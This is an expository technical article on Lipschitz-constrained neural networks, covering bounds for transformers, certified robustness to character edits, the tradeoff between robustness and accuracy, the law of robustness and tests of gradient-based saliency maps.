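Switching from ordinary to distance-based attention did little harm on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, where the models predicted one character at a time. With a fixed learning rate, the best test loss was 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.008 for distance-based attention. Models with ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while those with distance-based attention trained with 18. Dividing each attention layer by its bound gave a best loss of 1.029, but with 16 layers instead of 8. Even then, the whole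 model isn't 1-Lipschitz, because its skip connections and other layers can still stretch distances.

*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes more of the transformer. It rescales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1, so the attention scores can't grow with the input. It replaces LayerNorm with a step that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also multiplies each block's output by a small number, such as 0.1, before adding it to the block's input. If every block has a slope of 1, 24 ordinary skip connections can stretch a distance by a factor of about 17 million, while 24 with a weight of 0.1 can stretch it by a factor of about 10.

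They aimed to make training stable. A small image classifier of this type reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without the usual learning-rate warmup. But they limited the slope only at the start of training, and the weights could grow freely afterward.

Newer theory still depends on bounded inputs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer whose attention layers are 1-Lipschitz only if their step size suits the range of the inputs. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

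### Limiting the weights throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout training. Their method relies on Muon, an optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix nearly orthogonal. The update's singular values are then all about equal to the learning rate η, so one step can raise the matrix's spectral norm by at most η. AdamW, the more common optimiser, does not guarantee such a limit.

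With Muon, even ordinary weight decay bounds the norm of a weight matrix. At learning rate η, decay of strength λ shrinks a norm w by ληw per step, and the update adds at most η, so growth stops at w = 1/λ. With a decay of 0.1, a norm that starts below 10 never exceeds 10.

The team also designed a spectral cap, which lowers the singular values above a chosen maximum and barely changes the rest. Computing the singular values at every step would be slow, so the soft version of the cap applies two polynomials to the whole matrix, first x − αx³ and then x + αx³. Suppose the maximum is 1 and an update has raised the largest singular value to 1.1. With α = 0.159, the cap returns it to 1 and lowers a singular value of 0.3 only to 0.2998. Spectral normalisation would lower the smaller value to 0.273.

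Newhouse and colleagues also had to change the architecture. They removed LayerNorm, used weighted averages for the skip connections, and divided the attention scores by the query's dimension d instead of √d. The new scaling makes attention 1-Lipschitz for inputs with a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 1. For larger inputs, their program first bounds the size of each layer's activations, then uses that limit to bound the slope.

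They trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of FineWeb, a collection of internet text. The bounds measure the size of a change by the largest RMS change to any token's vector.

| Network | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
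| Weight norms up to 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, weights not limited | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

Matching the baseline required four times as much text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴ on the model's slope. This bound guarantees that the next-token scores move by less than 1 only if an embedding changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, which is far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The bound grows this fast because two matrices of norm 16 can together stretch a vector 256-fold, and the limit on attention also rises with the activations that earlier layers could produce. The true slope is probably far smaller, since the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160.

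Results were better on smaller problems. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger baseline that may not have been well tuned. On CIFAR-10, simple networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619 were both about 45% accurate, but the accuracy of the network with the lower bound fell more slowly under attack.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies the limits that weight decay places on each layer's weight norm under Muon, which gives a bound on how fast a classifier's margin can change. With a decay of 0.1, ten layers would contribute a factor of 10¹⁰ to this bound. *Musec* (2026) reports that spectral norms reached 300 to 400 in a medium-sized language model trained with plain Muon, but stayed below 10 when the optimiser clipped them. However, tight control may make long training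 runs less effective. *MuonGS* (2026) lets the norms grow slowly, and its models, with up to a billion parameters, predicted text better than those trained with MuonH, which controls the norms more strictly.

### Small changes to text

All these bounds apply to changes in embeddings, but an attacker changes text. Newhouse and colleagues cap the RMS size of each embedding at 1, so replacing one token with another can move its embedding by up to 2. A bound of 10 then allows the next-token scores to move by 20, which is enough to overturn almost any prediction. Conversely, if the nearest other token is at a distance of 1, a certified radius of 0.3 covers no change to the text that anyone could type.

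Levenshtein edit distance avoids both problems. It is the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents classifiers that are 1-Lipschitz in this distance.

The network turns characters into vectors, so the method extends edit distance to sequences of vectors. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant in this distance. For a convolution, it is the sum of the norms of the kernel's slices, because one character affects several neighbouring outputs. Dividing each layer by its constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz. The margin, rounded down, is then the number of edits that provably can't change the prediction, so a margin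 of 2.5 certifies two edits.

The classifiers take individual characters as input and have a single convolutional layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version with the best certified result at one edit. The exhaustive check tries every possible edit.

| Dataset | Unaltered text | One edit, certified | One edit, exhaustive check | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 62.1 | 13.9 |
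| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 45.2 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 67.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 75.3 |

On AG-News, the certificate took about a hundredth of a second per text, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds because one text can have more than 85,000 neighbours at distance 1. But the certificate failed to certify over a third of the robust predictions. The constraint also lowered accuracy a lot. On SST-2, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% with ordinary training, though none of its predictions could be certified.

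Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Changing "now recommended" to "not recommended" takes one edit but reverses the meaning, and a good classifier's output should change.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why the method doesn't yet extend to transformers. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and existing fixes use ordinary norms instead of edit distance. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, is another obstacle because a one-character typo can change how it splits a word. Transformers that take single characters as input don't need a tokeniser, but they tend to classify text poorly.

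### Smoothness penalties in fine-tuning

Penalties are easier to apply to an existing language model. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, fine-tuned pretrained models with the extra term

λ · max D(f(x′), f(x)), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

averaged over the training examples. Here x holds the embeddings of a text, f gives the predicted probabilities, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The search for the worst x′ took a single gradient step. Unlike adversarial training, the penalty compares the model with itself, so it doesn't use the correct label.

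BERT's accuracy on unaltered text rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a much larger test of the same skill. The method also limits how far each update can change the model's predictions, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. With ε = 0.00001, the penalty smooths the model within a very small distance of each embedding, probably much smaller than the distance to any other token's embedding.

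A later method, JacHess, penalises both slope and curvature in the model's intermediate layers and outputs. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reduces the computation needed by sampling only some of each layer's dimensions. It also applies a smaller penalty to the less smooth layers, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes a version that applies the penalty to separate, unlabelled text. Neither version provides a proven limit on the slope.

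### What this means for large language models

In the largest models, developers have limited weights to keep training stable, not to certify predictions. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon that limits the query and key matrices. In the *Musec* experiments, this variant left the other matrices with high norms, so it gives no useful bound for the whole network.

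None of the studies described here certifies a large language model's answers against typos, paraphrases or inserted instructions. For now, someone who needs a guarantee about text can use a small character-level classifier or a majority vote over randomly edited copies of the text, though the vote's guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

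## What smoothness costs in accuracy and expressiveness

Practitioners choose how strongly to smooth a network by setting the weight of a penalty, the Lipschitz constant or the amount of noise. Smoothing at full strength produces a constant function, and even moderate smoothing usually lowers accuracy. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 from 0.3% to 61.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.0% to 87.0%. Researchers disagree about whether such a drop is unavoidable.

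### A limit that is too tight for its loss

Rosca and colleagues show how smoothness constraints can reduce accuracy on a toy problem called two moons, in which a four-layer network has to separate two interlocking crescents of points. An ordinary network and one with a gradient penalty both separated them well, but the network fitted the data badly when spectral normalisation held every layer's norm at 1. Raising the allowed Lipschitz constant to 10 mostly fixed the problem, as did enlarging the crescents.

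Dividing a 10-Lipschitz network's scores by ten gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decision boundary. The smaller constant therefore doesn't rule out a good boundary, but it limits how much the cross-entropy loss falls when the network separates the classes. Suppose two points from different classes are 0.2 apart and a single score separates the classes. A 1-Lipschitz network can give the points scores of 0.1 and −0.1 at best. Its probability for the correct class is then 0.525 and its loss is 0.644, only slightly below the 0.693 it would get by giving both classes a probability of 0.5. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, the scores can be 1 and −1, and the loss falls to 0.313.

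### Features that predict well but break easily

In some problems, no choice of loss would help. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed such a problem, with one reliable feature and many weak ones, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). In a version with convenient numbers, the label is +1 or −1, and the first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 10,000 other features is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

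Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The average therefore has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time, much more often than the first feature does.

Suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06. This can't change the sign of the first feature, but it can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features of one class then have the same distribution as those of the other, and their average points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

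A more sophisticated classifier has the same problem. To be right more than 95% of the time, it has to rely on the weak features when they contradict the first one, and the attacker can make them contradict it whenever the first feature is correct. If the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95δ/0.05, or 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that, for some distributions, every robust classifier must ignore features that predict the label.

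But the conflict depends on which norm measures the attacker's changes. Moving 10,000 features by 0.06 each is a change of length 6 in the 2-norm. An attacker limited to length 0.5 can shift the average of the features by only 0.005, and a classifier that uses this average is still right 99.4% of the time.

### Classes that lie apart

The two classes in that example overlap, because the noise can produce the same input for either label. Photographs of different things are rarely so close. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, prove that if every member of one class is at least 2r away from every member of the other, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust. It uses the sign of

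f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / 2r,

where d₋(x) and d₊(x) are the distances from x to the nearest member of the negative and positive class.

For a positive image, d₊ is 0 and d₋ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the image by s changes each distance by at most s, and f by at most s/r. The score therefore can't fall below zero until the image has moved by r. The same argument works for negative images with the signs reversed.

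Yang and colleagues recommend limiting the slope only near the data, because networks with a global limit seemed either too inflexible or too hard to train. But their own function f satisfies a global limit, since they prove that its slope is at most 1/r everywhere. They show that a good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Learning f is the harder problem, because it depends on the distance to every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a few of them.

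In one set of experiments, networks with smaller slopes near the data were more accurate, both on unaltered images and under attack. TRADES, which penalises the largest difference between a network's output at an image and its output at any nearby image, produced the smallest slopes. A gradient penalty, which acts only at the training images, had less effect than the researchers expected.

Even when classes don't overlap, their closeness can limit the accuracy that can be certified at a given radius. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, with one class below 1 and the other above. A classifier can be right almost everywhere, but for the 10% of inputs within 0.1 of the border, a change of 0.1 is enough to reach the other class. Certified robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1 therefore can't exceed 90%.

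*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) calculates such limits for several datasets. On a version of the two moons dataset, with a perturbation radius of 0.15 in the infinity-norm, training for certification raised certified robust accuracy by 5.1 points to 84.24%. The upper limit was about 1.5 points higher, so most of the remaining gap to 100% came from the data, and no training method could have removed that part.

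### The scale of the loss

Dividing the scores of any ordinary feed-forward network without attention by its Lipschitz constant, L, makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) conclude that the constraint limits how fast a classifier's scores change on either side of a boundary, but not which boundaries it can draw.

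1-Lipschitz networks have fitted classification boundaries chosen to be difficult. One reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs with random labels, which it could only have memorised. Another fitted the outline of a Koch snowflake, a jagged curve that is almost a fractal. In regression, however, the network has to match the slope of the target function, so a 1-Lipschitz network can't fit the line 2x, whose slope is greater than 1.

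The constraint does change what the loss rewards. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a single score f(x), the cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + exp(−s·y·f(x))),

where s is a scale that is normally 1. Béthune and colleagues call s the temperature, while many other papers divide the scores by the temperature, so their high temperature corresponds to a small s.

A small example shows the effect of s. Ten positive examples lie at 0 on a line, nine negative examples at −2, and one negative example at 0.2. The table gives the 1-Lipschitz function with the lowest total loss. With a single 1-Lipschitz score, the certified radius is the score's absolute value.

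| Scale s | Score at −2 (nine negative) | Score at 0 (ten positive) | Score at 0.2 (one negative) | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | −1.88 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 100% | 45% |

With s = 1, the loss is nearly a straight line over these scores, so training mostly maximises the average margin. It gives the ten positive examples a wide margin even though this worsens the margin of the example at 0.2. With s = 50, examples with a wide margin add almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the difficult one.

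As s approaches zero, training finds the classifier with the largest average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that this classifier can be wrong almost half the time even when the classes don't overlap. At the accurate end of the tradeoff, the ideal classifier scores each input by its signed distance to the best possible boundary. No other classifier with the same accuracy has larger certificates, but constructing this one requires already knowing the boundary.

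A 1-Lipschitz convolutional network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a suitable scale. Béthune and colleagues therefore attribute part of these networks' poor reputation to the default scale.

Their analysis also explains why ordinary training makes networks so steep. An unconstrained network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores, and L must grow without limit as the training loss approaches zero. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Removing that extra steepness would probably have reduced accuracy very little.

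### Choosing the scale

Training a network with Lipschitz constant L at a scale of 1 is equivalent to training a 1-Lipschitz network at a scale of L. Chiron and colleagues varied L on CIFAR-10. All figures in the table are percentages. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Lipschitz constant | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 | Certified robust accuracy at 36/255 | Calibration error |
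|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1 | 47.5 | 55.9 | 23.0 |
| 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 | 13.5 |
| 16 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 | 1.6 |
| 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

Lowering L from 128 to 4 reduces ordinary accuracy by about ten points and raises certified robust accuracy from almost zero to 62.1%. Lowering it further to 1, the popular default, makes the network worse in every column, so the default is a poor choice here unless the loss has a larger scale to compensate.

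Chiron and colleagues' method, LiST, sets L automatically. After each epoch, it finds the number T by which to divide the scores so that the confidences fit a set of held-out images. A T above 1 means the network is overconfident. LiST then divides L by T, so an L of 40 and a T of 1.25 give a new L of 32. Once L settles, LiST freezes it and adds the held-out images to the training set. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 changed the result by less than 3%.

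The resulting network had a calibration error of 0.8% and an ordinary accuracy of 86.6%, but a certified robust accuracy of only 34.5%. (The paper reports 25.8% in a separate experiment for what appears to be the same setting.) Well-calibrated confidence is useful, but it doesn't produce the largest radii.

For larger radii, Chiron and colleagues subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, much as Lipschitz-margin training does. An offset of 3 gave 76.9% ordinary accuracy and 63.1% certified robust accuracy. Both are close to the results for L = 4, but the calibration error was 1.2% instead of 13.5%.

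Without LiST, a practical approach is to train networks with a few widely spaced values of L and compare them at the radius that matters. Low accuracy on the training images suggests L is too small. High training accuracy with much lower validation accuracy suggests L is too large for the amount of data.

### Ignoring changes that matter

The target radius can be too large. Rosca and colleagues cite work by Jacobsen and others showing that networks can be vulnerable because they ignore changes that alter the right answer. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the right answer changes while the prediction stays the same.

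Suppose darkening ten pixels closes the loops of a handwritten 3 and turns it into an 8. If each pixel goes from 0 to 1, the change has length √10, or about 3.2. A network that classifies the 3 correctly with a certified radius of 4 must also classify the 8 as a 3. The certificate is valid, but it guarantees that the network is wrong about the 8. Certified robust accuracy doesn't count this as an error, because it uses only the label of the original image.

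This is hard to avoid with the 2-norm. Faint noise that changes each of the image's 784 pixels by 0.11 has about the same 2-norm as the ten dark pixels, so a limit on the 2-norm restricts both changes about equally, even though a person would ignore the noise and notice the new strokes.

One way to check a target radius is to find the nearest image of a different class for each image in a sample. If two such images are a distance D apart, no classifier can classify both correctly with certified radii that add up to more than D. With a target radius above D/2, any classifier will therefore fail on at least one of them. This check can miss changes like the redrawn 3 if the dataset has no similar 8.

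### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

Dividing an ordinary network's output by its Lipschitz constant L shows that a suitable 1-Lipschitz function exists, but not that a network built from 1-Lipschitz layers can represent it. For example, a plain stack of ReLU layers with spectral norms of at most 1 can't represent even |x|.

Anil and colleagues proved that a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a closed and bounded region if the family meets two conditions. First, the family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its functions. Second, for any two inputs and any two values no further apart than those inputs, some function in the family must take those values at those inputs.

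The proof builds the approximation in two stages. The first stage fixes one input x. For every other input y, the second condition gives a function that agrees with the target at both x and y, so it can't be far below the target near y. The maximum of finitely many of these functions is nowhere far below the target, and it still agrees with the target at x. The second stage repeats this for enough different inputs x and takes the minimum of the results, which removes the places where they are too high.

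GroupSort networks meet both conditions, since sorting two values returns their minimum and maximum. Brau and colleagues caution that the theorem uses the infinity-norm and does not immediately extend to the 2-norm constraints used for certification.

ReLUs can do the same job if the network has skip connections. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use layers of the form

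x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where W has a spectral norm of at most 1. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2) and b = 0, this layer turns (3, 5) into (5, 3) and leaves (5, 3) unchanged, so it sorts the pair. Any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. A chain of these layers can therefore reproduce it exactly if its slope never exceeds 1.

Their first theorem allows layers of any width and doesn't directly limit the norm of the first layer. Existing networks of this type do limit that norm, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A second theorem uses a new design that explicitly limits every layer and needs only d + 3 neurons per layer, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Most of these neurons carry a copy of the input forward so the network can add one flat piece at a time. A complicated function may still need very many layers.

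Both theorems apply only to networks with a single output. Murari and colleagues also prove a version for several outputs, but the networks in that version might not be 1-Lipschitz. A classifier could instead use a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each class score. Each score could then change by as much as the input does, so the certified radius for the same margin M would be M/2, about 29% smaller than M/√2.

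### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network with too few parameters may be able to fit its training data only by being steep. *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020) considers n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each with a random label of +1 or −1. A two-layer network can fit these labels with only about n/d neurons. The paper conjectures that any such network with k neurons that fits the labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). With n/d neurons, the Lipschitz constant would therefore be at least about √d, and keeping it from growing with d would take about n neurons, one for each point.

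One neuron per point is enough. Random points in many dimensions lie far apart, so each neuron can be set to respond only within a small cap around its own point, where its output rises to the right label with a slope of 10. The conjecture implies that no network can do much better than this simple construction. Bubeck and colleagues proved it in some special cases, such as when n is close to d. They also proved a weaker version that replaces the Lipschitz constant with the product of the layers' norms.

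Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the idea to deep networks and many other models. For a model with p parameters that fits noisy labels closely, they proved that

L ≥ √(nd/p),

apart from constants and logarithms.

The proof uses the fact that when the input dimension d is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost every input, so it is very unlikely to match random labels. For one fixed function and n labels, the chance is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

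CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 154 million | 1 |

A network needs about 50,000 parameters to fit 50,000 labels, but by this formula it needs 3,072 times as many to fit them with a slope of 1. This agrees with measurements of double descent, in which networks barely large enough to fit their data were the steepest.

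The slopes in the table are about 29 times smaller in pixel units. The theorem assumes inputs with a length of about 1, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has a length of about 29 when its pixels run from 0 to 1. A slope of 55 therefore becomes 1.9, and an image with a single score of 1 would still have a certified radius of about 0.5. Taken literally, the law doesn't rule out the usual benchmark radii, even for a very small network.

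The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, and the model fits them more closely than the true pattern alone would allow. Stopping training before the error falls below the noise level avoids the conclusion.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions barely vary across them. High-dimensional Gaussians and spheres do, and so do many distortions of them, but it is unclear how well photographs fit this description.
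- The weights are not astronomically large. The original conjecture has no such condition, so the theorem doesn't settle it.

The main theorem measures squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses. The theorem's assumption of isoperimetry is a more important limitation. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for general data, about n parameters may be enough instead of nd. *Does Order Matter* also mentions a lower bound for general data that grows like n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so apart from constants the bound hardly grows with the amount of data.

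Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with published experiments on MNIST, a comparison they call highly speculative. Each image has 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer independent ways. Assuming 15 to 150 effective dimensions, they estimated that a smooth fit needs one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, they predicted that at least 10 to 100 billion parameters are needed, still more than LipNeXt's two billion.

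### What more data buys

Under the law of robustness, extra noisy labels make a smooth fit harder. But extra images also help the network learn where the boundary between classes should be, and in practice this matters more. Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which Brau and colleagues cite, reports that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about five points each time the training set doubles. At that rate, gaining 20 points would take 16 times as many images, or 800,000 instead of 50,000.

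Generated images can supply the extra data, but computation then becomes the obstacle. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Brau and colleagues describe used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. They estimate a ceiling of about 90% and extrapolate that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

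A Lipschitz limit should let a network learn from less data, because it rules out the steepest ways of memorising the training set. Béthune and colleagues found that networks trained with a smaller s needed fewer images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy, though their accuracy levelled off sooner. They also prove that if a 1-Lipschitz classifier abstains whenever its score is below a margin m, a finite number of examples is enough for it to generalise, however large the network is.

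That number is too large to be useful, since it grows at least as fast as (1/m)ᵈ, which is 10³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 photograph and a margin of 0.1. Their advice that such networks can grow without risk of overfitting therefore has little support at realistic dataset sizes. Hu and colleagues saw signs of overfitting when they enlarged LipNeXt on CIFAR-10.

Whether extra data improves accuracy or robustness also depends on how the scale is set. When Chiron and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images, LiST raised L from 12.9 to 34.7. Ordinary accuracy rose from 71.7% to 86.9%, but certified robust accuracy at 36/255 fell from 37.4% to 25.8%. To enlarge the certified radii with extra images, it is probably better to hold L fixed or increase the offset as the dataset grows.

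## Checking whether gradient explanations have improved

Smoother networks usually have better-looking saliency maps, with less speckle and clearer outlines, but this doesn't prove that the maps explain the networks better. Stability, accuracy and readability need separate tests, because a map can have one without another.

Retraining produces a different network, so the new network's map may be clean and accurate but reveal nothing about the old one.

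### Four tests

| Test | Procedure | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Add slight noise that doesn't change the prediction, and compare the maps | Similar images get similar explanations | That the explanation is right, since a map that never changes would pass |
| Fidelity | Remove the pixels that the map marks as most important, and measure the drop in the score | The marked pixels affect the output | How the network uses those pixels |
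| Randomised weights | Replace the trained weights with random ones, and recompute the map | The map depends on what the network learned | That the map describes it correctly |
| People | Ask people to rate the maps or use them for a task | People find the maps clear or useful | That the maps match the network, unless the task checks this |

The test with randomised weights, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, takes the least effort, so it makes sense to do it first. It can expose a method that merely traces the edges in the image, because that method's maps would look much the same for an untrained network. Zhang and Zhu (2019) report in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* that only plain gradients, GradCAM (which uses the gradients at a late layer) and their variants passed. But the test checks the explanation method, not the training, so a pass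 for plain gradients is not evidence that smoothing has helped.

Fidelity is harder to test, because blacking out pixels creates an unnatural image that may confuse the network even if those pixels were unimportant. A method called ROAD instead fills in each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. Suppose the score for the predicted class starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over three rounds, each removing more of the marked pixels. The drops from the starting score are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. ROAD's summary score is the sum of these drops divided by the number of rounds plus one, which is about 0.38. A higher score means the map marks pixels that matter more to the prediction.

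This score depends on the network as well as the map. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) points out that changing the architecture or the training can raise the score without any change to the explanation method. A network that fails whenever any pixels are removed would score well with almost any map. A fair comparison of two networks should therefore also remove random pixels from each and report how much more damage removing the marked pixels does.

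Gradient explanations can be tested more strictly on images where the informative region is known. In BlockMNIST, a dataset from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), only one block of each image identifies the class, and its position varies. The gradients of ordinary networks often highlighted the uninformative block as well, because the same position held the informative block in other images. The paper's term for this is feature leakage, and it can occur even when the gradient map is perfectly stable.

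### Smoothing the features inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues applied most of these tests to networks with ordinary training, networks with adversarial training, and networks that combined adversarial training with a smoothing block near the input. The block blurs each channel of the network's features with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels using learned weights, and adds the result to the original features. Because the blur is part of the network, it affects the predictions as well as the maps, whereas smoothing only the map leaves the network as fragile as before.

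The table gives their results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity runs from 0, when all pixels have equal weight, to 1, when a single pixel has all the weight. The instability score, discussed earlier, is the change in the map divided by the change in the scores, so lower is better.

| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, with smoothing | ImageNette, ordinary | ImageNette, adversarial | ImageNette, with smoothing |
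|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Fidelity (ROAD) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The smoothing block also made the maps more similar under random noise than adversarial training alone did, especially on ImageNette. It had little effect on the instability score. On CIFAR-10 it removed 0.01 of the 0.22 that adversarial training had added, and on all three datasets the score remained slightly worse than the ordinary network's. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a simple average lowered the score to 2.52 on ImageNette, better than the ordinary network's, but raised it to 2.59 on CIFAR-10.

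The largest gain in fidelity, from 0.13 to 0.19, came with a loss of almost 30 points in ordinary accuracy. The tests used 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly, so the scores exclude images that the new networks had started to get wrong. For integrated gradients, fidelity rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST.

### Asking people

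The pilot study by Ross and Doshi-Velez showed participants altered images rather than saliency maps. They reasoned that if a network's gradients are meaningful, an attack that follows them should change an image in a meaningful way. Each of the 11 participants saw 30 altered digits, ten for each of three networks. Every image had made its network predict the digit the attacker intended. Without knowing the original digit, participants named the two most plausible digits or answered that none fitted. The network's mistake counted as reasonable if the participant named the attacker's target or answered that no digit fitted.

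| Judgement | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, read as the target | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST, reasonable mistake | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN, read as the target | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN, reasonable mistake | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

The penalised network did best in every row. But with so few participants, each percentage is based on only about 50 to 60 judgements, and the 16.4% represents about nine. The differences in reasonable mistakes between the penalised and ordinary networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. In written comments, participants called many of the penalised network's digits fairly convincing and said the other networks seemed to be fooled by spurious noise.

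Bhusal and colleagues showed maps for 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST and half from CIFAR-10, to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. For each image, the students saw one map from each of the three networks, in random order and without labels. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

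| Network | Enough information | Trust | Preferred side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

People clearly preferred the new maps, although smoothing added only 0.06 to the trust rating. But the participants could not check whether a map matched its network. On both datasets, the two networks they trusted more make about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as the ordinary one. A more demanding study would have people use the map to predict which of two changes to an image will alter the network's answer, and then check their predictions against the network.

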